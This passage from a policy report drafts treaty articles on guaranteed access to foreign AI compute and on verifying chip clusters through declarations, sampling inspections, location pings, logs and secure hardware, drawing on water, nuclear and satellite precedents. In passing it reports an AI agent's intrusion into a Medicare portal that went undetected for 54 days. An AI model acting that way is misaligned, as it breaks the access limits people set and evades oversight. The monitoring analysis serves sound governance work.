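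The case concerned office software, but a provider of AI services could cut off a customer in the same way. A treaty between H and D would not have prevented the European sanctions, but it could have required the provider to give notice and let the customer retrieve its data. Nayara was also able to take its claim to court because the provider did business in India. D's hospitals might not be able to do so if their provider had no office or assets in D.

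In June 2026, the US government's order against foreign users led Anthropic to shut down its Fable and Mythos models for everyone. With longer notice, the company might have had time to separate the users the order covered from those it did not.

A shortage of computing did not cause the cut-off in either case. If a treaty had only reserved chips for D, D's hospitals would have had working hardware but no model to run on it. The guarantee has to cover the model and the data as well as the chips.

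### A minimum flow for computing

French negotiators at Lake Lanoux offered Spain a minimum quantity of water, releases timed to its needs and a reserve for bad years. The first two have close equivalents for a cluster. H could reserve 2% of its capacity, or 2,000 chips drawing about 3 MW, for services in D that the joint commission has registered. These chips would have enough memory to hold about 125 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 chips each. H could rent them out at quiet times if it could free them within minutes when D's hospitals needed them.

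Computing time cannot be stored, so the third offer needs a different form, such as a copy of the model on D's own small cluster or an advance contract with a second operator. If the original developer withdrew its model, H's operator could switch the hospitals to a freely available one, provided they had tested it beforehand.

The treaty also has to settle which users come first in a power shortage. Article 10 of the Convention does not give any use automatic priority, but it requires "special regard" for vital human needs. A similar rule for computing would put hospitals in both countries before advertising or a new training run in H. H could accept this more easily than a rule that put all of D's users ahead of its own.

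The notice period before a cut-off should reflect how long D needs to replace the service. Six months may be reasonable for hospitals during a chip shortage, and a year if S decides to withhold chips, since the chips already installed keep working. The service would have to continue at its normal level throughout the notice period.

H will insist on a security exception. The treaty should let H stop an attack immediately, but only by suspending the user or job causing the danger. The suspension should lapse after a short period unless H renews it and gives reasons. If the model itself is dangerous, H may have to withdraw it everywhere, so D needs a tested substitute.

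The treaty needs a separate clause on sanctions. Under the UN Charter, a binding Security Council decision prevails over any other treaty, so the parties cannot promise to ignore such a decision, but they can agree to exempt hospitals and similar services from their own sanctions. The Security Council made a similar exemption in 2022, when it excluded humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions.

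### The host state's case against a duty of access

H can argue that it supplied the land, power and water for the cluster, and that D is asking for a claim on something D did not build. The Lake Lanoux award supports part of this argument. The tribunal noted that if France had given up its project, Spain could not have demanded another one to suit Spanish agriculture. Similarly, D cannot require H to build or expand a cluster for D's benefit, but it can ask for terms once H has decided to build and to sell to foreigners.

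Reserved chips are also expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 2,000 chips cost about $35 million a year, and a shortage could make them much more expensive. D should pay for the reserve, or else H's taxpayers or the operator's other customers would in effect subsidise D's hospitals. A guaranteed supply may also weaken D's incentive to arrange a backup, which it would still need if the cluster failed for technical reasons.

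The objection about security is harder to answer. A government that sees a new danger may be unable to prove it quickly or explain it without revealing secret intelligence, and it will not want foreign officials to delay its response. H may also value the threat of a cut-off as a way to influence D. D gains almost nothing if the security exception covers anything H calls a threat, but H will probably refuse to sign if an outside body must approve each use. A workable compromise would let H decide alone at first, but then require it to give reasons, protect registered services where it can and renew the decision regularly. This gives D less than a firm guarantee, but it would make a sudden and unexplained cut-off a breach of the treaty.

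### Model wording

The articles below continue the earlier draft. All figures in square brackets are for negotiation.

> Article 3: Notice and consultation
>
> 1. A Party shall notify the other Parties before it carries out or permits an act listed in Article 1(3)(a), (b), (c) or (e). The notice shall state the location, operator, size and purpose of the cluster or training run, the planned date and the results of any safety assessment.
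>
> 2. The other Parties may reply within:
>
> (a) [30] days for a cluster or a transfer, which any of them may extend once by [15] days;
>
> (b) [10] days for a training run;
>
> (c) [7] days for a release.
>
> 3. If a Party objects with written reasons, the Parties concerned shall consult in good faith for up to [30], [10] or [7] days respectively.
>
> 4. The notifying Party shall not begin the act or permit it to begin during these periods unless the other Parties consent. Afterwards it may proceed, but it remains responsible for any breach of its other duties.
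>
> 5. A Party that fails to give notice shall suspend the act until these periods have run, without interrupting any registered service.
>
> Article 4: Emergencies
>
> 1. Each Party shall require companies to report to it, within [24] hours of discovery, any unauthorised entry by an AI system into a computer system abroad, any theft of a covered model and any other incident that may cause serious harm abroad.
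>
> 2. Even if some facts are still unknown, the Party shall inform every potentially affected State within a further [12] hours, through a contact point that is always staffed.
>
> Article 5: Continued access
>
> 1. Each host Party shall ensure that registered services receive the capacity or level of service stated in the register, at the expense of the Party that depends on them.
>
> 2. A Party shall give at least [180] days' notice before it stops or reduces a registered service or permits a company to do so, and [12] months' notice before it withholds chips, parts or software.
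>
> 3. A Party may act without notice to stop a serious and immediate threat. It shall limit the measure to what the threat requires and give reasons within [24] hours. The measure lapses after [30] days unless the Party renews it and gives reasons.
>
> 4. Sanctions other than those required by the UN Security Council shall not apply to registered services.
>
> 5. If a service ends for any reason, the host Party shall ensure that its users can retrieve their data for at least [90] days.

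Paragraph 5(4) would bind only the parties. If a state outside the treaty imposed sanctions, as the European Union did on Nayara, a company with business there might still prefer to break its contract with D. H would then have to order the company to continue, or find another operator for the reserved chips.

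## Monitoring the clusters

D can check one of H's promises from its own territory. If the treaty guarantees D's hospitals a level of service, the hospitals can time every reply and record every interruption. But D needs inspectors to verify how many chips H has, whether anyone has moved them and whether a developer has started a covered training run without notice. The inspectors have to find and count the chips before they study what the chips do, because a complete record of one cluster's work doesn't show what H is doing on a cluster it never declared.

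*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately, while most technical methods need years of research. Governments that allow more physical access can rely less on technology. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus on chips that are already monitored, and they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds drop.

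### Declarations

H would begin by declaring each covered cluster to the joint commission. A useful declaration lists the cluster's location, operator, main users, electrical capacity, network layout and the serial number of every AI chip. It requires no foreign access to the site, and operators could prepare it now from their purchase and maintenance records.

A declaration shows only what H knows and chooses to report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes one way to cross-check a declaration. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm that notice before granting access. Two companies would have separate records of the same run. This adds little if the same company develops the model and operates the cluster.

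Declarations also make a breach easier to prove. If inspectors find 10,000 undeclared chips in H, D does not have to show what the chips were doing, because failing to declare them is itself a breach.

### Satellite images and power data

D can buy satellite images without H's consent. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but H can close its airspace to them.

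The trigger proposed in Article 1, 60,000 H100-equivalents, is well above this limit. Detection is therefore a smaller problem for an early-warning treaty than for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Detection is still not certain, however. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out.

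Getting electricity records requires H's utilities to cooperate. The records are more useful for checking a declared cluster than for finding an unknown one, since other industries also draw steady power. H's cluster should draw about 150 MW, so if the meter reads 200 MW, the operator has to explain extra demand equal to that of another 33,000 chips. A low reading proves less, because some chips may be idle. Neither images nor meters show what the chips are computing or for whom.

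A treaty can protect this kind of observation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses against interfering with satellites and other national means of monitoring, and seven against concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two states, so including them in a compute treaty with three or more parties would be new.

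### Chip supply records

Supply records can show that some chips are not in any known building. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If these companies reported their output, an inspectorate could compare it with what the parties declare.

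The calculation compares the chips delivered to a state with the chips that state can account for. Suppose S reports that its companies have delivered 130,000 chips to H. H declares 100,000 and has papers for another 10,000 that it scrapped or sold abroad. H then has to explain the remaining 20,000.

Current records of AI chips are too incomplete to rule out large undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners and could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times as many as H's cluster contains. Some of these may be doing ordinary work for small companies, but a million chips could fill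 large undeclared sites.

S would have to compel its companies to report and share the totals with the commission. Paperwork alone is also not enough to track individual chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the old method, in which employees followed a production run from the factory to its destination and accounted for every sealed crate. That is too expensive for millions of chips. If each chip were instead registered at the factory, the records would improve over time, and inspectors would eventually have to search only for chips sold before the register began.

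Employees can reveal some of what other monitoring misses. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Credible reports would trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. Small sites are again harder to find, because fewer people know about them.

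### Location checks

A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, about his team's study of ways to locate exported chips. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four conditions. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and satellite positioning were not secure enough.

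In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in known places can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner claims. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the reliability of the check depends on how well that key is protected.

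CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This can show that H's chips are still in the right region, but not which of two neighbouring buildings they are in or, close to a border, which country.

Pinging chips is a cheap way to check their location. Feldgoise's team simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. He still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the policy institute IAPS, also judged pinging feasible and relatively cheap, and recommended combining it with a central register of chips.

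A critic in Tech Policy Press objects that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to H's cluster, whose users may be anywhere in the world. Location checks help inspectors count chips but do not show who is using them.

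### The US Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require such checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

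The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *Chip Security Act Passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee*. The bill doesn't specify a method, so inspections, sworn statements from companies and pings could all qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill refers only to "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. A treaty should require inspections at random times or on short notice to avoid this weakness.

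The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

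Nvidia's later actions lend his account some support. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how locations will be verified.

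In early December, lawmakers were still trying to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee also backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

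Even if it becomes law, the Act will do little for D directly. It covers chips abroad, so it would not apply to clusters in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, explained that under the 2025 version companies would keep the location data and notify the US authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. D would receive this information only if S agreed by treaty to share it.

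The Act would also not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Licences would make smuggling less useful, but they could also let S switch off H's cluster. If S adopts them, the treaty should treat refusing a licence as a decision to withhold software, which requires 12 months' notice under Article 5.

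### Counting chips on site

Inspectors who visit a cluster can count its chips and install cameras so that none leave unnoticed. A demanding precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of just over two per facility.

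Inspectors would not have to examine all 100,000 of H's chips. Suppose 1,000 are missing. The inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from H's declaration and ask the operator to show them those chips. Each pick has a 99% chance of being a chip that is present, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same calculation for other gaps gives these results:

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
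|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 16 | 5% | About 17,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the cluster, unless that share is very small. At five minutes a check, four inspectors could complete 300 in a little over six hours. The inspectors must choose the serial numbers themselves after they arrive, and they need a reliable way to confirm that each chip is the one listed. A missing chip does not prove cheating, because chips fail and operators replace them, but the operator should have a record of each removal.

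The last row of the table shows that a random check would almost certainly not detect the absence of sixteen chips, which can hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model. Preventing the theft of a model therefore depends on protecting the file. The calculation also covers only declared sites, so inspectors could find all 100,000 chips in place while H ran a second cluster elsewhere.

### Operating logs

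Inspectors have to check whether the operator of H's cluster is using it to serve hospitals or to train a model without notification. Operators already record which jobs run on which chips. Scher and Thiergart propose using these records for "compute accounting", in which inspectors verify the use of enough of the cluster's working time to show that the rest is too short for a prohibited run.

H's cluster provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and one of 10²⁵ takes about 7 million. If inspectors confirm the records for 90% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 7.2 million are far too few for the larger run but just enough for the smaller one. If 10% went unconfirmed every month, the total would be enough for the larger run in under ten months. The commission should therefore add up unconfirmed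 chip-hours from month to month.

Much of the technology for collecting logs already exists. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence records how busy each GPU is, how much power it draws and the state of its connections, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia has published the code of the program that gathers the data, so operators can inspect it. But the program sends the data to a service run by Nvidia, so S's leading chip company would know more about H's cluster than D would. The treaty would have to specify which of these readings the commission receives.

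Power readings show how heavily the chips are being used but are a poor guide to what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably identify a job from its power use if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead them. Temporary access to the code would help, but developers will resist giving it.

Logs are more useful after an incident. If someone used H's cluster to attack a bank in D, the operator's logs could show which customer was using which chips at the time. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, so an operator that deleted its logs after a month would no longer have had the relevant ones. A treaty should require operators to keep logs for a year or two.

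### Network limits

Inspectors can rule out some uses of a cluster without reading any code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas a model answering questions sends and receives mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could run models efficiently, but the groups would be too poorly connected to train a frontier model together.

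A slow connection could take hours to send one full set of training updates, which is about as large as the model file, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. The same connection can send a page of text in a fraction of a second. A single group of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could limit connection speeds with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables and switches and to monitor them afterwards. The main uncertainty is whether methods of training over slow connections will improve. Better methods would weaken the limit, so the commission would have to review the permitted speed regularly.

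H would not accept this limit on a cluster that it built for training. The limit would suit the 2,000 chips reserved for D's hospitals, or a site that H has declared is used only to run models. But it cannot show whether those models are being used harmfully. An AI agent breaking into D's banks sends and receives little data and could operate normally within one group.

### Re-running declared work

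If a developer declares a training run, inspectors can check it by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the code and data for each stretch of training. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random, rerun each from the saved copy at its start and check whether the result matches the saved copy at its end. Small differences are normal because chips do not always round numbers in the same way, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance.

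Sampling makes this practical. Suppose 5% of the record of a 29-day run is false. A random sample of 59 stretches would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch, however short the stretches are. If each covers one hour of work by H's whole cluster, 1,000 chips would need 100 hours to repeat one stretch and about eight months to repeat all 59. If each covers ten seconds, the same chips could repeat all 59 in under 17 hours. These times assume that the smaller cluster works as efficiently as H's. The shorter stretches would also require the developer to save the model's state far more often.

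Inspectors cannot repeat the work without the developer's model, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose repeating it in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak them, though they think building one would be very difficult. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the parties could build and guard such a centre jointly. No such centre exists for AI verification, so a treaty signed next year could not rely on this method.

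Re-running also shows only that the declared work took place as described, not that the resulting model is safe or that the developer did no other work on undeclared chips.

### Secure hardware

Hardware that reports reliably on its own activity could reduce the need for inspectors to see secrets. Some of it is already on the market. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which protects code and data from others with access to the machine and can confirm which software is running. Two states could use it to test a model with a program they had both agreed on. Each would learn the result without seeing the other's model or questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that this protection is probably not secure against every state-level attack.

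Operators could also add devices to existing clusters. The Board describes power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send signed readings to inspectors. These devices would make logs harder to falsify, but they measure activity from outside and cannot show what the chips are calculating.

A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, places a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. If someone tried to open the casing, it might destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic expect such hardware to be in production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars,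 while the most pessimistic think useful verification between states is impossible.

Because the estimates are so far apart, a treaty should allow for secure hardware without depending on it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose powering chips off if monitoring leaves doubt, and verifying that they stay off. That would work for a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, but a faulty sensor could cut off D's hospitals. If the treaty also guarantees access, inspectors would have to exempt registered services from a shutdown and monitor them more closely instead.

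### Assurance against secrecy

Every method that gives D more confidence also reveals something about H. The classic example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but those visits could also be cover for spying. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

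A hypothetical calculation shows that neither number of inspections, three or seven, had a technical basis. If 100 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3% chance of reaching it, and seven a 7% chance. Inspectors would have visited the most suspicious sites first, which would have improved the odds, but no seismologist could have shown that seven inspections were safe and three were not. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

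The article applies this lesson to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs. To check that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might examine how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. From these checks, inspectors could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work on national security. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building. This is true of most large clusters, since the same chips can serve a hospital, an intelligence agency and a developer training a new model.

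Better technology helps only partly, because software that is better at detecting a prohibited run in a stream of readings is also better at extracting secrets from it. Even repeated simple reports that a laboratory complied could reveal the timing of its experiments, and future software may extract more from data that looks harmless today. War on the Rocks therefore argues for "filterability", which means that inspectors should receive proof of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. It concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible against a determined state.

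A treaty can still limit what leaves the site. The commission needs to know whether the unconfirmed chip-hours exceed a limit, but it does not need a list of H's experiments. Reports at fixed intervals would reveal less than reports at the end of each run. H could keep a copy of everything the inspectors take away, and the commission could delete raw data after settling any questions. D has no frontier laboratory that could exploit H's secrets, so H may worry more about D sharing the data with other governments than about D using it. Restrictions on sharing the data could make H more willing to admit inspectors.

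### Inspections triggered by anomalies

Many arms control treaties let one state demand an inspection of another, called a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not used this right against suspected violators backed by a great power. D would have a further reason not to demand an inspection, because its hospitals depend on the state it would be accusing.

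Their proposal, which came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, removes the need for an accusation. A monitoring network would continuously gather data on power grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with readings that operators send voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when a state asked. Unusual data would also trigger an inspection automatically, even if no government wanted to request one.

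In the Trail smelter case, the arbitral tribunal set in advance the sulphur reading at which the company would have to cut its emissions, so nobody had to accuse Canada first. An unusual reading from a computing cluster should lead only to questions and a visit, because a sudden rise in power use might come from a prohibited run, a busy week or a broken meter.

The hard part is setting the triggers, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose the commission checks 20 declared clusters every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It would face about ten false alarms a year. A less sensitive trigger with a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce about one, but it would miss more real violations. The commission would have to revise its triggers often, because operators change their chips and models every few months.

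If alarms are frequent, H may demand a limit on the number of visits each year, which would revive the argument of 1963. A better safeguard would be to give the operator a few days to explain each alarm from its records. This should resolve most false alarms, and inspectors would visit only if the explanation was inadequate.

### Model wording

These articles continue the earlier draft and rely only on methods available now. They are illustrative, and the figures in square brackets are to be negotiated.

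> Article 6: Declarations and records
>
> 1. Each host Party shall declare every covered cluster to the joint commission within [60] days of joining this Treaty and update the declaration every [3] months. The declaration shall state the cluster's location, operator, main users, electrical capacity and network layout, and the serial number of every AI chip.
>
> 2. Each supplier Party shall report every [3] months how many AI chips its companies have delivered to each of the other Parties, and shall share the results of any location checks on those chips.
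>
> 3. Each host Party shall require operators to record which customer used which chips and when, and to keep these records for [2] years.
>
> 4. No Party shall interfere with lawful satellite observation or deliberately conceal a covered cluster from it.
>
> Article 7: Inspections
>
> 1. Inspectors shall visit every declared cluster at least [twice] a year on [48] hours' notice. They shall check enough randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of detecting that [1]% of the declared total is missing.
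>
> 2. The joint commission shall set the trigger levels for inspections and review them every [6] months. If a reading reaches a trigger level, the operator has [72] hours to explain it. If the commission's technical staff do not accept the explanation, an inspection shall begin within [5] days without a request or vote by any Party.
>
> 3. Inspectors may collect only the data listed in the annex to this Treaty. The host Party may examine and copy everything they remove from the site. No Party may pass the data to a State outside this Treaty.
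>
> 4. An inspection shall not interrupt a registered service.

H will probably object most to paragraph 7(2), which lets inspectors in without H's agreement to each visit. If H insists on a right to refuse, the treaty could let it propose another way to resolve the doubt within the same five days, such as supervised access to the logs. An unexplained refusal should then count as a breach, so that H could not escape scrutiny by keeping the inspectors out.

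## Setting up a joint commission or a jointly owned facility

Under the draft articles so far, the joint commission keeps the register of essential services, revises the thresholds and sets the readings that trigger an inspection, so whoever controls its votes will control much of the treaty. H, S and D could also own some of the computing together. States have shared control of dams, uranium plants and satellites through both commissions and joint ownership, and these arrangements differ mainly in how much the host gives up.

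### The commission on the US-Canadian border

The International Joint Commission, which proposed the first payment for damage from the smelter at Trail, has three members from Canada and three from the United States, and decides by majority. The 1909 *Boundary Waters Treaty* requires the commission's approval for a dam that changes the natural water level on the other side of the border, unless the two governments make a special agreement. The commission can require the builder to protect or compensate people on the other side. On most other questions, it issues a non-binding report. If the commissioners split evenly, each side reports separately to its own government.

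Each country pays its own commissioners and half the joint costs. The commission can take evidence under oath, and both countries agreed to pass laws that let it compel witnesses.

The International Joint Commission's *History of the IJC* claims that the commission has resolved more than 100 matters since 1912, and its *Dockets* lists 126 cases. These totals probably overstate its success. Clamen and Macfarlane, in *The First Century of the International Joint Commission*, point out that nobody keeps an official count of how many recommendations the US and Canadian governments followed, and that the governments seldom send it a case likely to divide the commissioners by nationality. The governments negotiated the St Lawrence Seaway and Columbia River agreements outside the commission. When it turned to pollution, which meant restraining industry, they often avoided it, cut its funding and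 ignored its advice.

Clamen and Macfarlane, one of whom worked for the commission for over three decades, credit its successes mostly to the scientists and engineers on its boards, who serve in a personal capacity and often reach findings that differ from what their governments wanted. H and D could copy this practice, but the whole institution would be harder to copy because Clamen and Macfarlane think it depends on the two countries being similar and neither being mainly upstream. Canada and the United States each need the commission to restrain the other. H has the cluster and D has nothing comparable, so H would lose little by ignoring a commission that could only advise.

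### Dams with several owners

Mali, Mauritania and Senegal founded the Senegal River organisation (OMVS, from its French initials) in 1972. Guinea, where the river rises, joined in 2006. The Manantali dam stands entirely in Mali, but under a 1978 convention the three founders own it jointly, along with the Diama dam near the river's mouth. They also jointly guaranteed the construction loans. The organisation's ministers decide unanimously, and every member must approve in advance any project that would significantly change the river.

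Joint ownership survived the violence of 1989 between Senegal and Mauritania. The two governments closed their border and broke off relations, but the organisation kept working. The dams have been less successful in other ways. Manantali was finished in 1988 but produced no electricity until 2001, and the calmer water behind the dams helped to spread schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

D could similarly buy the 2,000 chips it needs in H's cluster. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including a share of the building, they would cost $80 million, a little over two years' rent at the rate used earlier. The operator could not then rent them to a higher bidder, but H could still cut their power. Mali has the same physical control over Manantali, though stopping the turbines would also cut power to its own cities. H would have a similar reason not to cut the power if the jointly owned chips served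 hospitals in both countries.

### Centrifuges under three governments

Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, which can make fuel for reactors or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany combined their centrifuge programmes in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The company raises its own money and sells fuel services commercially. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German energy companies own the rest. A separate Joint Committee, on which each of the three governments has one vote, supervises security, safeguards and transfers of the technology. It decides unanimously, so any one government can block a transfer that the company and the other two governments want.

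This division of labour would suit a cluster. The operator could run the business, and governments would vote only on acts that might endanger other states, such as letting a new model leave the site.

Urenco also shares the use of its technology without sharing the design. A further treaty, made in 1992 between the three governments and the United States, covers its plant in New Mexico. Local staff there operate the centrifuges as a "black box", without access to the classified design. D might receive a backup copy of a model on similar terms, sealed inside secure hardware, although that hardware may not withstand an attack by a capable state.

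These controls did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A veto over official transfers does not protect against an employee who copies the plans, and a trained model would be easier to copy than a centrifuge.

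### Satellites and votes tied to use

Intelsat built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone but wanted an international project to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964, two years after passing the law that launched the project.

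Votes followed each country's estimated use. Forethought, a research organisation, puts the initial American share at 60.1% and the lowest it could fall at 50.5%. Newcomers could take at most 17% of the votes, so a low of 50.5% implies a starting share nearer 61%. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members had not agreed on budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, 8.5 extra points were enough. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

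The United States promised to renegotiate in return for a quick deal on its own terms. The permanent agreement of 1971 (United Nations, 1981) limited any governor to 40% of the votes and divided the excess equally among the others. Decisions could be made by four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or by all but three of the governors regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the other governors could therefore overrule the United States unless at least three of them sided with it. Members invested in proportion to their use, and all users paid the same rate for the same type of service.

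Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and had a near-monopoly for over a decade. After regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, the members privatised it in 2001 but required the new company to keep some public duties. Under the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), a small intergovernmental body checks that the company maintains global coverage, serves its "lifeline" customers and gives everyone fair access. If the company goes bankrupt, governments may give its radio frequencies only to a successor that accepts the same duties. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 and kept its satellites running.

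H could use its permits in the same way, by allowing a cluster to connect to the power grid only if the operator signed a public service agreement that also bound any later owner. But the satellite agreement has a gap that D should avoid. Its rule on equal access applies when capacity is available "on a commercial basis", which would not help D's hospitals in a shortage.

| | US-Canadian commission | Senegal River dams | Urenco | Intelsat before 2001 |
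|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2 states | 3 states, later 4 | 3 states | 11 states at first, later over 100 |
| Voting | Majority of six commissioners | Unanimity | Unanimity, one vote per government | Weighted by use, with larger majorities for important decisions |
| Funding | Equal shares of joint costs | Loans guaranteed by the owners | Owners' capital and sales | Investment in proportion to use, plus charges |
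| Powers | Approves some works; otherwise advises | Owns and runs the dams | Controls transfers and security | Owned and ran the satellites |
| Access to secrets | Can compel witnesses | Little secret technology | Shared by the three; sealed equipment elsewhere | Members shared inventions, but US law restricted military technology |
| Main weakness | Governments can avoid or ignore it | Slow to deliver electricity | Theft of its designs | Lost its market to competitors |

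### Proposals for AI

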